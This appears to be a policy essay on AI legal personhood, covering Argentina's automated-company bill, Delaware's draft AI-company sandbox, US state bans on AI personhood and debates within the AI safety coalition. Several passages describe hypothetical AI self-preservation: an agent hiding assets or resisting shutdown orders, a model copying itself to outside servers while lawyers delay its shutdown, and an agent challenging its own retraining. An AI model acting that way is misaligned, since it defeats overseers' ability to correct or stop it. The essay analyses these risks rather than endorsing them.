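Fines deter ordinary companies partly because people inside them lose money or jobs, and prosecutors can also charge executives. Harari asked about companies where nobody has those reasons to be careful. Milei's answer also depends on how developers build the agent. Dissolution would not deter an agent that had no interest in continuing to exist. An agent that valued its survival highly might obey the law, but it would also have a reason to hide assets or resist a shutdown order, which is what the safety coalition fears.

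At least one AI executive sided with Harari. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft said that AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop, according to The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026).

### The Argentine bill

The bill that Milei's government sent to Congress in May is much broader than his article and more cautious about AI. It would replace the 1972 general companies law. Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, a law firm's summary, lists changes to shareholder agreements, single-member companies and digital signatures, as well as the new automated forms.

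This bill is easily confused with Super RIGI, a separate bill that offers tax, customs and currency incentives for investments above $1 billion. Convergencia Latina's *Lower house approves Super RIGI bill in first vote* (2026) reports that the lower house passed Super RIGI on 24 June by 130 votes to 106, with seven abstentions. The government presented the companies bill to a Senate committee the same day. The lower house vote on Super RIGI is not evidence of support for AI-run companies.

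The bill's most autonomous form is modelled on the decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a body that runs on rules written into blockchain software. According to the legal analyses that The Next Web cites, even a DAO would need a human representative for any act that requires a person's signature and, where money-laundering rules apply, a human compliance officer. The human promoter who set it up would have unlimited liability for its obligations at formation. Directors who configure or supervise an AI system would remain answerable for what it does.

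These rules do not fully answer Harari. A promoter who is liable for obligations at formation might not be liable for what the company does years later, and a representative who signs a contract may not have chosen its terms. The original text let AI systems make administrative decisions without requiring that a person be responsible for them, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026).

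Federico Sturzenegger, the minister of deregulation, defended the bill before the Senate's General Legislation Committee on 24 June. Ybarra (2026), in *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*, quotes him as saying there was no reason to think the new companies would be less safe. But no country had a comprehensive legal framework for such companies, so there was little experience to support either confidence or alarm. Muñoz (2026), in *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*, lists the objections as concerns about liability, state control, money laundering and jobs.

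The committee heard twelve more speakers on 11 August, according to Senado de la Nación's *Con abogados y emprendedores, continuó el tratamiento sobre la Ley General*. Ricardo Nissen, a specialist in company law, said the bill would serve only to free business owners from responsibility. Matías Álvarez, who heads the government's financial intelligence unit, replied to the worry about money laundering by saying the bill kept and strengthened existing controls. Sebastián Heredia Querro, a lawyer and blockchain entrepreneur, argued that founders were leaving Argentina because places such as Delaware had laws better suited to business.

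Eight days later the government retreated. Patricia Bullrich, who leads its senators, told the committee that automated companies would need concrete human control, so that someone would be responsible if one of them caused a disaster. At the same hearing the committee's vice-president, Senator Daniel Bensusán, objected that nobody would be responsible for the harm these companies did (La Arena's *Bensusán cuestionó sociedades de IA* (2026)).

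The change may require less human involvement than it first appears. Bullrich spoke of "physical" people, but also said that the management body should include at least one competent *persona jurídica*, a term that covers companies. If the final text lets a company fill the role, the responsible human could be someone behind that company rather than a member of the management body. Cámara de Diputados' *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, a separate lower-house bill, also covers automated companies and has "human responsibility" in its title.

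The government's bill was still in committee on 20 August, according to El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026), and iProfesional expected no Senate vote before the second week of September. The government had given up the fully automated company within three months but kept the rest of its reform. In coalition theory's terms, it treated full autonomy as a secondary aspect.

### Delaware's supervised trial

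Delaware's plan began as a resolution in 2025. Senator Stephanie Hansen, who supported it, said that testing AI agents in corporate governance would put the state ahead of others, according to Delaware News. Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, then formed a group to work out how a trial might operate, according to the Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission's annual report (2025). In April 2026 the billionaire Mark Cuban wrote on X that a state should let anyone form a company using an AI agent and a stablecoin, a digital currency with a steady value. Governor Matt Meyer replied "On it!", Spotlight Delaware reports.

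The Delaware General Assembly's draft *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC). The draft would test the AIC for 30 months in a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial in which companies may be exempt from some rules.

Only an organisation formed under Delaware law could apply, so an individual would first have to set up a company. The applicant would describe what it wanted to test, explain the risks, and list the laws it wanted to be exempt from. It would also have to swear that it could shut the AI agent down. A committee of ten voting members, chaired by the secretary of state, would normally decide within 30 days. An agency could refuse an exemption from any rule it administers, and criminal and consumer protection laws would always apply.

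A successful applicant would form the AIC, provide its capital and become its single "member", roughly its sole owner. The applicant would then appoint an AI agent to manage the business. The AIC could do anything lawful except banking, for up to 24 months. It would have to tell everyone it dealt with that the state did not endorse it and that the test would end. Under the draft's definitions, the AIC could test its business only with other organisations, not with individual consumers.

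The draft would also have courts presume that an AI agent knew whatever it could derive from its training, and that it intended any result an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen. A court could therefore hold the AIC responsible for deliberate wrongdoing without deciding whether the agent has a mind.

### The liability shield

The liability shield is the main incentive to join the trial. A business is generally liable for what its agents do on its behalf. If an AIC was "adequately capitalized" at the time of its conduct, its member would not be liable just because the AIC acted as the member's agent. To qualify, the AIC's assets would have to exceed its liabilities by more than a minimum set by the secretary of state, with at least that minimum held in cash or similar assets.

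Suppose the minimum is $100,000 and the AIC has liabilities of $400,000. It would need more than $500,000 in assets, including at least $100,000 in cash. If its agent then made a mistake that cost a supplier $3 million, the supplier could claim against the AIC, which could pay only a fraction of the loss.

The member would lose the shield if it used the AIC for fraud or a willful violation of the law, or if it let the AIC do business that the member knew, or should have known, fell outside the company's stated purpose. The exception for willful violations is broader than it sounds, because the draft defines "willful" to include cases where the violator should have known that the law prohibited the conduct.

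Another clause might leave the member much less protected, because it requires the member to add capital whenever necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalised and lets creditors enforce this duty. After the mistake in the example, the AIC would have liabilities of $3.4 million and need more than $3.5 million in assets. Read literally, the clause could let the supplier make the member cover most of the shortfall. If courts rejected that reading, the supplier would bear most of the loss. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, considers the shield too generous, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

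### The promoters and what they gain

Patibanda-Sanchez promoted the draft with John Nay, chief executive of Norm Ai, which leads the state's partnership with industry on the project. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argue that a ban would fail because the technology already makes autonomous business possible, and that a legal identity would give injured parties someone to sue and make an agent's conduct traceable. They expect this business to move offshore, beyond the reach of any court, if the United States has no such framework.

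This argument is weakest for the operators its supporters most want to catch, because people who want to run an anonymous AI business have little reason to apply for a trial that requires capital, records and regular reports. The trial could still show how cooperative companies behave, which lawmakers would need to know before writing permanent rules.

Stan (2026) notes in *Delaware AIC* that Patibanda-Sanchez, the official who would run the scheme, wrote the case for it with the founder of the firm building it. Her office would gain considerable power. She would chair the committee, administer the trial or choose who does, appoint two of the committee's voting members, and set the minimum capital.

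Delaware also collects more than $2 billion a year in corporate taxes and fees, about a third of its revenue, according to TechSpot, which reports that Patibanda-Sanchez has pointed to the fees that AICs could generate. The draft sets an annual tax of $1,000 for each AIC, so even 10,000 of them would pay only $10 million, about 0.5% of the present total. The state probably has more to gain from remaining the place where American companies register. Quinn reports that nearly 2.3 million businesses are registered there, including more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500 (*Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, 2026).

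Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez promise to test autonomous commerce "in daylight", but under the draft, the state's public records law would not cover what participants submit to the trial's administrators. Officials could share these records with other agencies, including federal and foreign ones. The committee could publish interim reports and would have to publish a final one within six months of the last trial. In the meantime, a safety group or journalist would have no right under that law to see a participant's incident reports, even if an agent had done serious damage. The exemption would protect trade secrets, but outsiders would find it harder to judge whether the trial is working before legislators decide what should follow it.

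### Comer's inquiry

James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Governor Meyer on 26 October to ask for documents about the AIC. According to TechSpot, he wanted details of safety assessments and of the industry's involvement, and warned that his investigation could lead to federal legislation restricting state AI initiatives. Meyer's office said it was reviewing the letter.

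Federal preemption of AI law usually means overriding a state's limits on AI, but Comer's warning raised the possibility of overriding a state's permission for it. Safety groups that defend state laws might find this awkward if they also want people to control every AI-run company. They could support a narrow federal rule on such companies without accepting preemption of safety laws.

The letter is weak evidence of a settled Republican position. Comer sent it to a Democratic governor eight days before the midterms, and he loses the chair when Democrats take the House in January. *House Democrat warns 13 Trump allies to save their records* (Sprunt, 2026) names Robert Garcia as his successor. Garcia's early letters concern people close to President Trump, and he may have little interest in continuing an inquiry into Delaware.

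The AIC was still a draft on 19 November, according to Quinn, and legislators were likely to introduce it in 2027. Because it includes a tax, it would need votes from three-fifths of the members in each chamber to pass.

### Property, lawsuits and political spending

Company law offers a route to AI independence that avoids the question of whether an AI system deserves rights. A company can already own things and appear in court, so an AI system that controlled one could use those powers without holding any rights itself. Whether the system would be independent depends on who could overrule it.

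| Decision | Who would make it under the Delaware draft |
|---|---|
| Daily business, including contracts and purchases | The AI agent |
| Paying out profits | The AI agent or the member; only the member receives them |
| Starting a lawsuit in the AIC's name | The member |
| Retraining the agent or appointing another | The member |
| Closing the AIC | The member, the trial's administrator or the Court of Chancery |

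An AIC would own property separately from its member, and the agent could decide how to use that property. The agent would not own a share of the business. Any money left after the AIC closed and paid its debts would go to the member.

Under the draft, only the member could start a lawsuit to enforce the AIC's rights, although Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, who promote AICs, write that an AIC could sue "at the agent's direction". An agent therefore could not use the AIC to challenge its own retraining or shutdown unless the member agreed to bring the case.

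Political spending is the least restricted of the three. In his article, Harari warned of AI companies that would litigate and donate without human direction. Since the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision in 2010, American companies have been able to spend on elections as freely as super PACs do. The Delaware draft has no clause on political spending, and it gives an AIC the power to do whatever is "necessary or convenient" for its stated purpose. An AIC that traded office supplies could argue that campaigning against new limits on AI agents was convenient for its business.

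The administrator could dissolve an AIC that acted outside its purpose, violated public policy, or harmed the state's residents. The member could also stop the spending or retrain the agent to support something else, so the spending would probably serve the member's interests as long as the member paid attention. But a member who owned many AICs might not notice every donation. A simple ban would also be easier to enforce than a rule that requires judging each company's purpose.

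The draft also includes rules meant to prevent an AI system from owning its own company. An AIC cannot be the member of another AIC, and every member must name a living person as its representative. But an ordinary Delaware company can be a member, and Nay argued in a 2023 essay in *Science* that the laws of several states do not clearly stop an AI agent from running an ordinary company with no human in charge. If that is right, such a company could apply to own an AIC, and its human representative might do little more than sign forms. The draft allows the committee to reject the application but does not require it to.

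### Independence without a rights movement

No AI rights group is among the known promoters of either plan. Most of the twelve people who spoke to the Argentine committee on 11 August were lawyers, and the rest were public officials, a judge and technology entrepreneurs. A rights group might have welcomed one of the plans without taking part, but the promoters did not need its support to put proposals for AI-run companies before legislators.

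These backers did not argue that AI systems would benefit, either. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez wanted to make agents accountable and useful to business. Milei came closest when he wrote about an agent that valued its own survival, but he described that survival as something the state could threaten and did not argue that the state should protect it.

AI rights groups would have reasons both to support and to oppose the Delaware draft. The AI Rights Institute wants independent systems to be held responsible for their own conduct, and an AIC would be liable for what its agent did. But the agent could not keep its earnings or refuse retraining. UFAIR wants a review before deletion, while the draft would accept only applicants that can terminate their agents and would let officials close an AIC immediately.

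The plans had commercial promoters but no moral advocates, or "bootleggers" but no "Baptists" in Yandle's terms. The promoters have little reason to seek a moral partner while they can make their case on investment and accountability, especially a partner that might one day demand wages for the agents. They are therefore less likely to ally with AI rights groups than their shared interest in legal standing would suggest.

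The two plans only partly support the idea that AI legal personhood advances more easily through company law. Delaware's officials worked on the AIC for months with little national controversy. In Argentina, however, company law specialists were among the critics, and the government dropped full automation after a dispute over liability. States can also use company law to restrict AI, and some exclusion bills would bar AI systems from managing companies.

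A trial could create its own supporters. The Delaware act would expire 36 months after enactment unless legislators renewed it, so businesses that had invested in AICs would have reason to lobby for an extension. They would then be an organised group with a financial stake in the legal standing of AI-run companies, even if none of them thought that AI systems had interests of their own.

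## Who united to ban AI personhood in US states?

Since 2022, legislators in twelve states have tried to keep AI from having any legal status of its own. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed laws to this effect. The other eight include Ohio, Wisconsin, Missouri, Oklahoma and Washington. Delaware's officials, by contrast, are designing a legal form for AI agents to use.

Austin Smith, Lucius Caviola and Heather Alexander examined all these bills in their May 2026 study, *Denying Personhood to AI*. They found four main motives: religion, liability for harm, child safety, and opposition to the "rights of nature" movement, which wants the law to treat rivers and other natural objects as persons. Many of the bills share almost the same wording. The researchers found virtually no organised opposition to the bills and little input from experts on AI or consciousness. They think the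 bills are premature, so they are not neutral, but readers can check their account against the text of the bills.

### Farm animals, rivers and the first bans

In February 2022 Tammy Nichols, a Republican in the Idaho House, proposed that the state never grant personhood to "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, animals, and inanimate objects". Read literally, this could have covered people, who are animals, and corporations, which are arguably inanimate objects. Within a week Nichols proposed a new version that said "nonhuman animals" and protected corporations.

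Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, reconstructs the debates from recordings of the hearings. Nichols told senators that the agriculture industry had raised the issue with her because it feared animal personhood would disrupt its business. She conceded that nobody was seeking nonhuman personhood in Idaho and called her bill "proactive". Her examples from other states were an orangutan that had been granted personhood abroad and kept it after moving to Florida, and a Texas brothel that planned to give robots workers' rights. Liebman, who runs a law school's animal justice programme, considers the sponsors' examples apocryphal. The House passed the bill by 50 votes to 17 and the Senate by 30 to 5. The governor signed it on 31 March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

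North Dakota's 2023 law grew instead out of fears that digital systems would replace human government, according to Bloomberg Law's *Conspiracy Theories Give a Boost to State Efforts to Tackle AI* (2023). The original bill would have denied personhood even to corporations and government bodies. Legislators removed the prohibition and passed a general definition of "person" for interpreting the state's code. Smith, Caviola and Alexander count this as an exclusion law, but Liebman does not group it with Idaho's and Utah's laws.

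In Utah, a constituent suggested the idea to Representative Walt Brooks, who says he laughed at first. He then searched online and decided that environmentalists were using personhood as a weapon. Six residents spoke against his bill at its first hearing in January 2024. One of them, Nan Seymour, belonged to a group that wants legal personhood for the Great Salt Lake. Another cited a survey in which 60% of Utahns supported a rights-of-nature approach to protecting the lake. Liebman's account of the hearings mentions nobody who spoke for AI.

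Utah's law bars the state's courts, agencies, local governments and legislature from recognising eleven categories of things as legal persons, including AI, weather, plants, bodies of water and astronomical objects. The House passed it 58 to 11, and the Senate passed it 19 to 6 without debate.

In November 2024 voters in Everett, Washington, gave legal rights to the Snohomish River. Three months later Representative Hunter Abell, a Republican, introduced a bill against what he called "a radical, anti-development agenda", as Rost recounts. Abell was responding to the river vote, but his bill used Utah's list of eleven categories and so covered AI as well. Bills in South Carolina and Missouri copied the same list and definitions.

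Florida's legislature had responded to a similar campaign in 2020, when residents of Orange County sought rights for two rivers, by barring local governments from granting rights to any part of nature. That law did not mention AI. The river disputes would probably have led to bans even if no one had worried about AI, so a vote for one of these broad bills is weak evidence of what a legislator thinks about AI.

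### Bills aimed at AI

In 2025, legislators began writing exclusion bills that dealt only with AI. Ohio's House Bill 469 is the best known, partly because the comedian Stephen Colbert devoted a monologue to it. Its sponsor, the Republican Thaddeus Claggett, chairs the House Technology and Innovation Committee, according to Pluribus News' *States want to clarify*, and that committee held the hearings.

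The Ohio bill defines AI as any software, machine or system that can simulate humanlike cognitive functions such as learning or problem solving. This expressly includes artificial superintelligence and applies regardless of what a system is called. The bill declares these systems "nonsentient entities" for all purposes of state law and would bar them from marrying, owning property or managing companies. Under the bill, if researchers found strong evidence in 2040 that a new kind of system could suffer, it would remain legally nonsentient in Ohio until the legislature changed the law.

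Wisconsin's Assembly Bill 959 would also have barred AI systems from marrying or having any other legal rights or responsibilities, and declared that they are not conscious, sentient or self-aware, according to *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (Alexander and Caviola, AI Frontiers, 2026). Because an AI system could hold no responsibilities, a person it injured would have had to seek compensation from its developer, owner or user.

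Missouri's bills use nearly the same language as Ohio's. The official summary of *HB 1462*, which Representative Amato sponsored in the Missouri House in 2025, describes an "AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act". Amato introduced the act again in 2026 as *HB 1769*, and Representative Miller introduced it separately as *HB 1746*.

Tennessee passed a shorter law. Its sponsors had announced a bill to exclude AI and machines from the legal meaning of "person", "life" and "natural person". The final law, which took effect as Public Chapter 781 in April 2026, appears narrower. According to the summary on FastDemocracy, a website that tracks legislation, "person" in the state's code does not include AI, an algorithm, software, hardware or any type of machine. The House passed the bill 93 to 2 and the Senate 26 to 6.

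| Measure | Status | What it covers | Declares AI non-conscious? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho HB 720 | Law, 2022 | AI, nature, nonhuman animals and objects | No |
| North Dakota HB 1361 | Law, 2023 | The meaning of "person" in the state code | No |
| Utah HB 249 | Law, 2024 | Eleven categories, including AI | No |
| Tennessee HB 849 / SB 837 | Law, 2026 | AI, software, hardware and machines | No |
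| Wisconsin AB 959 | Not enacted | AI | Yes |
| Missouri HB 1462, 1769 and 1746 | Not enacted | AI | Yes |
| Ohio HB 469 | Not enacted | AI | Yes |

None of the four laws addresses whether AI is conscious. The bills that address it have attracted most of the publicity, but no state has enacted one so far.

Since September 2026, Kentucky Representative Adrielle Camuel has announced a bill to confirm that AI is not a person and that nobody can use it as a shield from criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). Camuel is a Democrat, while Nichols, Brooks, Abell and Claggett are Republicans. Meanwhile, Ohio legislators were unlikely to pass any AI regulation before their December deadline, according to *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends* (Trau, 2026). If House Bill 469 misses that deadline, legislators will have to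 reintroduce it in 2027.

### Who supports the bans, and why

Religious conservatives have given the most sweeping reasons. Asked how he could be sure that AI would never have inner experience, Claggett cited *imago dei*, the doctrine that God made only human beings in his image. He has said that AI systems will "forever and always be non-sentient", and that a talking donkey would still not be human. Senator Mark Pody of Tennessee wanted a line between man-made systems and "God-created life", according to Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026). Ehrett, writing for the socially conservative Institute for Family Studies, also bases the case against AI personhood on the created nature of human beings.

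Other sponsors talk mainly about liability. Cody Maynard, a Republican in the Oklahoma House, said that AI "should not have any more rights than a hammer would", according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. He wanted to stop companies from blaming accidents on their AI. The Oklahoma House passed his bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. A Democrat can support this argument without sharing Claggett's theology, as Camuel's bill suggests. The votes in Oklahoma and Tennessee were so lopsided that many Democrats must have voted in favor.

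Of the four motives, child safety is the weakest reason for these bills. Pody's co-sponsor in Tennessee, Michele Reneau, referred to people who had formed intense attachments to chatbots and then killed themselves. But chatbots have no legal rights now, and teenagers can still become attached to them. A ban also would not have helped Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character Technologies much, because the company relied on its users' right to hear the chatbot's words, which a ban would not affect.

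Some safety organisations also oppose AI personhood. *The Future of Life Institute Endorses Avoiding the Creation of Digital Minds* quotes the "No AI Personhood" principle from the Future of Life Institute's Pro-Human AI Declaration. Under that principle, AI systems must not receive legal personhood, and nobody should design them "such that they deserve personhood". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI testified for the Ohio bill.

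Populists are harder to place. The right-wing Epoch Times published Terjesen and Ryall's essay *Why States Are Right To Reject AI Legal Personhood* (2026). On the left, Move to Amend rejects constitutional rights for AI as firmly as for corporations. It would have trouble joining the sponsors, though, because the laws of Idaho, Utah and Tennessee leave corporate personhood intact. It might have preferred North Dakota's original bill, which would have stripped corporations of personhood too.

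### An advocacy coalition or a coalition of convenience?

Members of an advocacy coalition share policy core beliefs and coordinate significantly over years. Legislators in different states have clearly influenced one another, and Smith, Caviola and Alexander found ample evidence of coordination across state lines. Identical wording doesn't prove close cooperation, because anyone can copy a published law. Still, the sponsors have introduced similar bills for more than four years, which makes them the most stable part of the movement.

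The link between these sponsors and the safety organisations is much weaker. Steinhauser's testimony in Ohio is the one clear case of direct support for a bill, and there is no sign of a joint campaign or shared funding. But both groups seem to agree that people should control AI and answer for what it does. This is a policy core belief, and a coalition could form around it.

The Future of Life Institute and Claggett disagree about whether a machine could ever deserve rights. The institute asks developers not to build systems that would deserve personhood, which makes sense only if such systems might be possible. Claggett thinks no machine could ever qualify. If a legislator proposed banning experiments intended to produce sentient AI, the institute would have reason to support the ban, but on Claggett's view it would prohibit something impossible. Both can oppose AI personhood today because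 a bill that excludes AI from personhood doesn't require them to settle this disagreement.

For now this is a coalition of convenience. It is easy to join because supporters give up nothing by banning rights that no AI system has. Joint work on a measure that required them to give something up, such as compulsory audits of AI developers, would be better evidence of a lasting alliance. Federal preemption could also test the alliance. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 called for an end to state-by-state AI regulation, though it did not mention personhood. Republican sponsors who defended their states' authority against a president of their own party would be taking a political risk alongside the safety groups.

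### What companies did

AI companies have mostly stayed out of the dispute. The only known exception is TechNet, which testified against the Ohio bill's definition of AI and its liability rules. No company appears to have campaigned publicly for a ban, although a ban would help companies whose executives reject AI rights.

The contents of the bills may explain this. Tennessee's law excludes machines from the word "person" but adds no liability rule, so it leaves developers in much the same legal position. Ohio's bill assigns responsibility for harm, which could cost them money. If so, companies will ignore bills that only define "person" and oppose those that change who pays for harm. One case of opposition is too little to confirm this, and lobbyists can also object to bills privately.

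Companies might have more reason to resist a proposed constitutional amendment in Minnesota against free speech for AI than to resist bans on AI personhood, because developers have used free speech as a defence in court but none has yet needed its chatbot to be a legal person. Alexander and the philosopher Jeff Sebo discussed the amendment in a local newspaper in May 2026.

Farming in Idaho was the industry that most clearly influenced an exclusion law. In Yandle's terms, farmers were the bootleggers, with a commercial reason to keep animals from gaining rights, and conservatives who wanted to protect the special status of human beings were the Baptists. Bills that cover only AI do nothing for farmers, yet they have spread faster than the earlier ones, so the movement no longer seems to need farmers' support.

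### The case for a ban

Supporters of the bans argue that a person must always be answerable for what a machine does. Sital Kalantry, the law professor who criticised the sponsors' theory of personhood, explained to SAN that if a self-driving car were a legal person, someone it injured might not be able to hold the company that made it liable. Michael Froomkin, a law professor at the University of Miami, agreed that personhood would let a program's developers argue that they are not responsible for it.

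Another argument is about power. Even Alexander and Caviola accept in AI Frontiers that a highly capable system could use property, contracts and control of companies to gain wealth and influence at people's expense. Copying makes the problem worse, because if each AI system had a vote, a company could create a million voters overnight. Safety groups can find this alarming without settling any question about consciousness.

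There is also a case for acting early, as Pody wanted to do, while AI is "still in its infancy". No business yet depends on AI personhood, so nobody has much to lose from a ban. Public choice theory, as Licon applies it, partly supports this timing, because once a few companies profit from a legal status for AI, they will organise to keep it.

### The reply that bans are premature

Critics answer that American law already denies rights to AI, so the bans change little at present. According to Alexander and Caviola, the bans mainly stop judges from recognising AI personhood on their own authority. Judges seem unlikely to do that anyway. Liebman notes that courts asked to recognise animals as persons have repeatedly said that legislatures should decide such questions, and courts would probably be at least as cautious about software.

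The bans also leave the harder liability questions open. Froomkin points out that in some states it is unclear whether a chatbot is a product or a service, which fall under very different rules. A lawyer for someone harmed by a chatbot must deal with that uncertainty first. A law that settled it would help injured people more than one declaring that the chatbot is not a person.

Alexander and Caviola do not think today's language models should be legal persons, but they say the bans would rule out options such as AI property rights, which Salib and Goldstein have argued for. They would rather prohibit specific things that seem dangerous, such as letting AI systems vote or access bank accounts, and let researchers test narrow forms of legal status on a small scale.

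Rost's more modest proposal is to add a sunset clause, which would make a ban expire unless legislators renewed it. None of the bills contains one. Oklahoma could have banned AI personhood for ten years and then reconsidered. Alternatively, a law could require a review if the National Academies found that the science had materially changed. Britain did something similar for animals when it set up a standing committee to advise Parliament on sentience. Supporters of the bans would lose very little by accepting a sunset clause, unless, like Claggett, they regard the question as permanently settled.

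These laws are ordinary statutes that a later legislature can repeal by a simple majority, so Rost overstates the case in writing that they close the question permanently. Utah's law forbids even the state legislature to recognise AI personhood, but one legislature generally can't bind the next in this way, so the main obstacle to repeal would be political.

Rost also fears that a legal declaration could discourage research. In 1996 Congress barred federal health officials from using certain funds to promote gun control. The rule did not forbid research on gun violence, but funding for it fell by 96%. Rost concedes that the exclusion bills do not restrict research money, so the comparison is loose. The fear applies mainly to declarations about consciousness, and no state has yet enacted one.

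### Could a ban create its own opposition?

A ban could provoke the movement that its sponsors want to prevent, because it gives opponents a specific law to challenge in court and campaign against. Listing AI beside animals and rivers also gives a common grievance to the defenders of all three, who had little reason to work together before. A declaration that AI can't be conscious may draw in scientists who would have ignored a dispute about liability.

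The best evidence of this so far comes from Utah. In January 2025 the Nonhuman Rights Project, which seeks legal rights for animals, sued the state over its law, arguing among other things that it violated the separation of powers. A trial court dismissed the case in May without ruling on those arguments, because it found that the dispute was not one a court could decide. A win could also have removed the ban on AI personhood, but the group was acting for animals.

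The researchers Alexander, Caviola and Rost have each written against the bills and proposed alternatives, but they have not organised a campaign for repeal. UFAIR and the other AI rights groups do not appear to have made the bans a central issue, and none of them testified in Ohio.

By contrast, later measures won more support in state legislatures. Among lower-house members who voted, 75% supported Idaho's ban in 2022, 84% supported Utah's in 2024, and 98% supported the 2026 measures in both Tennessee and Oklahoma. The comparison is rough because the states differ. The later measures may also have passed more easily because they no longer threatened efforts to protect a lake by making it a legal person.

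If stronger opposition appears, it may come first from businesses. The laws already in force don't settle whether an AI agent can run a company that is itself a legal person, so an entrepreneur in Utah could still try. Ohio's bill would bar AI systems from managing companies there. If Ohio passed it and Delaware went ahead with its trial, a Delaware company with an AI manager might be unable to operate in Ohio. Its owners would have a financial reason to fight the ban, but no such company exists yet.

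## Could AI rights divide the people who want AI regulated?

People who fear that AI could cause a catastrophe disagree about whether AI rights would make one more likely. The Future of Life Institute opposes AI personhood because it expects rights to weaken human control. The law professor Peter Salib, who also works on AI safety, wants capable AI systems to have property and contract rights because he thinks they may otherwise attack people. Both want to protect people, so they disagree mostly about how to do it. Coalition theory suggests that allies can usually tolerate this kind of disagreement. Tolerating it becomes harder when some of the allies also care about AI systems for their own sake.

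### Why rights could obstruct a shutdown

*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) names four prominent people who worry that AI rights would prevent people from switching off a dangerous system: Yoshua Bengio, Max Tegmark, Yuval Noah Harari and Mustafa Suleyman. Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, told the Guardian in December 2025 that AI models already showed signs of self-preservation in experiments, and that giving them rights would eventually mean people were not allowed to shut them down. Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, discussed the same danger with Harari at Davos in January 2026. The published account of their panel describes granting robots rights and then building superintelligence as "the dumbest thing we've ever done in human history".

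Suppose a regulator finds that a model is copying itself to outside servers and orders the developer to shut it down. The developer can already ask a court to suspend the order, which could delay the shutdown. If the model had rights, a lawyer acting for it could ask for the same suspension even if the developer agreed with the regulator, and two days of argument might give the model enough time to finish copying itself.

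Bengio's objection to AI rights is about danger, so it would still apply to a system that could suffer. He and Jonathan Simon helped write a 2023 report that found no obvious technical barrier to building AI that meets the indicators of consciousness in leading scientific theories.

Suleyman objects more broadly. In an August 2025 essay, he predicted that companies would soon be able to build AI that seems conscious but isn't, and that many users would believe in its consciousness strongly enough to campaign for AI rights and even citizenship. He thought research on "model welfare" would feed such delusions, make people more dependent on chatbots and complicate existing struggles over rights. He wanted companies to avoid building systems that seem conscious. He published another warning about model welfare in September 2026.

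Welfare researchers can answer that Suleyman is assuming the result of the research he wants to discourage. Naaman and Pasquale (2026), in *The Dangerous Politics of AI Consciousness*, doubt that research could settle whether AI is conscious. They argue that a test can measure what a system does, but people must still decide whether the result amounts to consciousness. They see disputes over AI consciousness as proxies for disputes over whether AI should have legal and moral protection, and cite Anthropic's recent ban on abusing its models as an example of a trend toward such protection. If they are right, better science alone won't end the disagreement within the safety coalition.

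### The argument of *The Rights Monster*

*The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) combines the argument about control with one about consciousness. Erik Hoel is a neuroscientist at the research nonprofit Bicameral Labs, and Anthony Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute. The title echoes the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", an imaginary being that gets so much pleasure from resources that a society trying to maximise total happiness would have to give it everything.

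They ask whether AI could qualify as a natural person, like a human being, or as a juristic person, like a company. They trace the distinction to a commentary by Pope Innocent IV, who accepted that a monastery could hold rights, but not the same kind as a being with a soul.

Hoel and Aguirre argue that natural personhood requires a unified conscious experience that lasts over time, can be strongly good or bad, and belongs to one particular self. They think the architecture of current neural networks makes consciousness unlikely. They add that even if these networks were conscious, it would be the wrong kind of consciousness for personhood, because frontier systems increasingly work as swarms. A single model can hold thousands of conversations at once and play a different character in each, so it is hard to say who the person would be.

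Alexander and Simon, who defend rights for some future systems, disagree with the other pair of researchers mainly about systems that nobody has built. The two pairs largely agree about today's language models, and neither sees a persistent identity in billions of short-lived, overlapping copies. Alexander and Simon think a robot would be an easier case if its memory and all its thinking were in its own hardware and nobody could back it up.

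The argument about personhood also doesn't settle the question of welfare. Many brief experiences might not add up to a person, but some of them could still be painful. A welfare researcher could accept everything Hoel and Aguirre say about natural personhood and still ask for something like animal cruelty laws for AI.

The paper's case against juristic personhood is about power. Hoel (2026) summarizes the paper in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”* and gives the familiar example of voting, where copied AI systems would soon outnumber people.

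Alexander and Simon don't propose giving AI the vote, and neither do Salib and his co-author Simon Goldstein. Hoel and Aguirre reply that almost any right would lead to others. People find it much easier to see a mind in an AI system than in a company, and an AI system can argue for its own rights. Hoel also thinks AI-run companies, such as those Delaware may test, would be a shortcut to AI rights, because the AI would in effect get the rights that companies have gained over centuries.

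The history of companies only partly supports this. Companies gained many rights, including the freedom to spend money on elections, but they still can't vote for president. This suggests that legislatures and courts can grant some rights without granting them all. An AI system that argued for itself might be harder to resist than a company was, though companies have had plenty of lawyers to argue for them.

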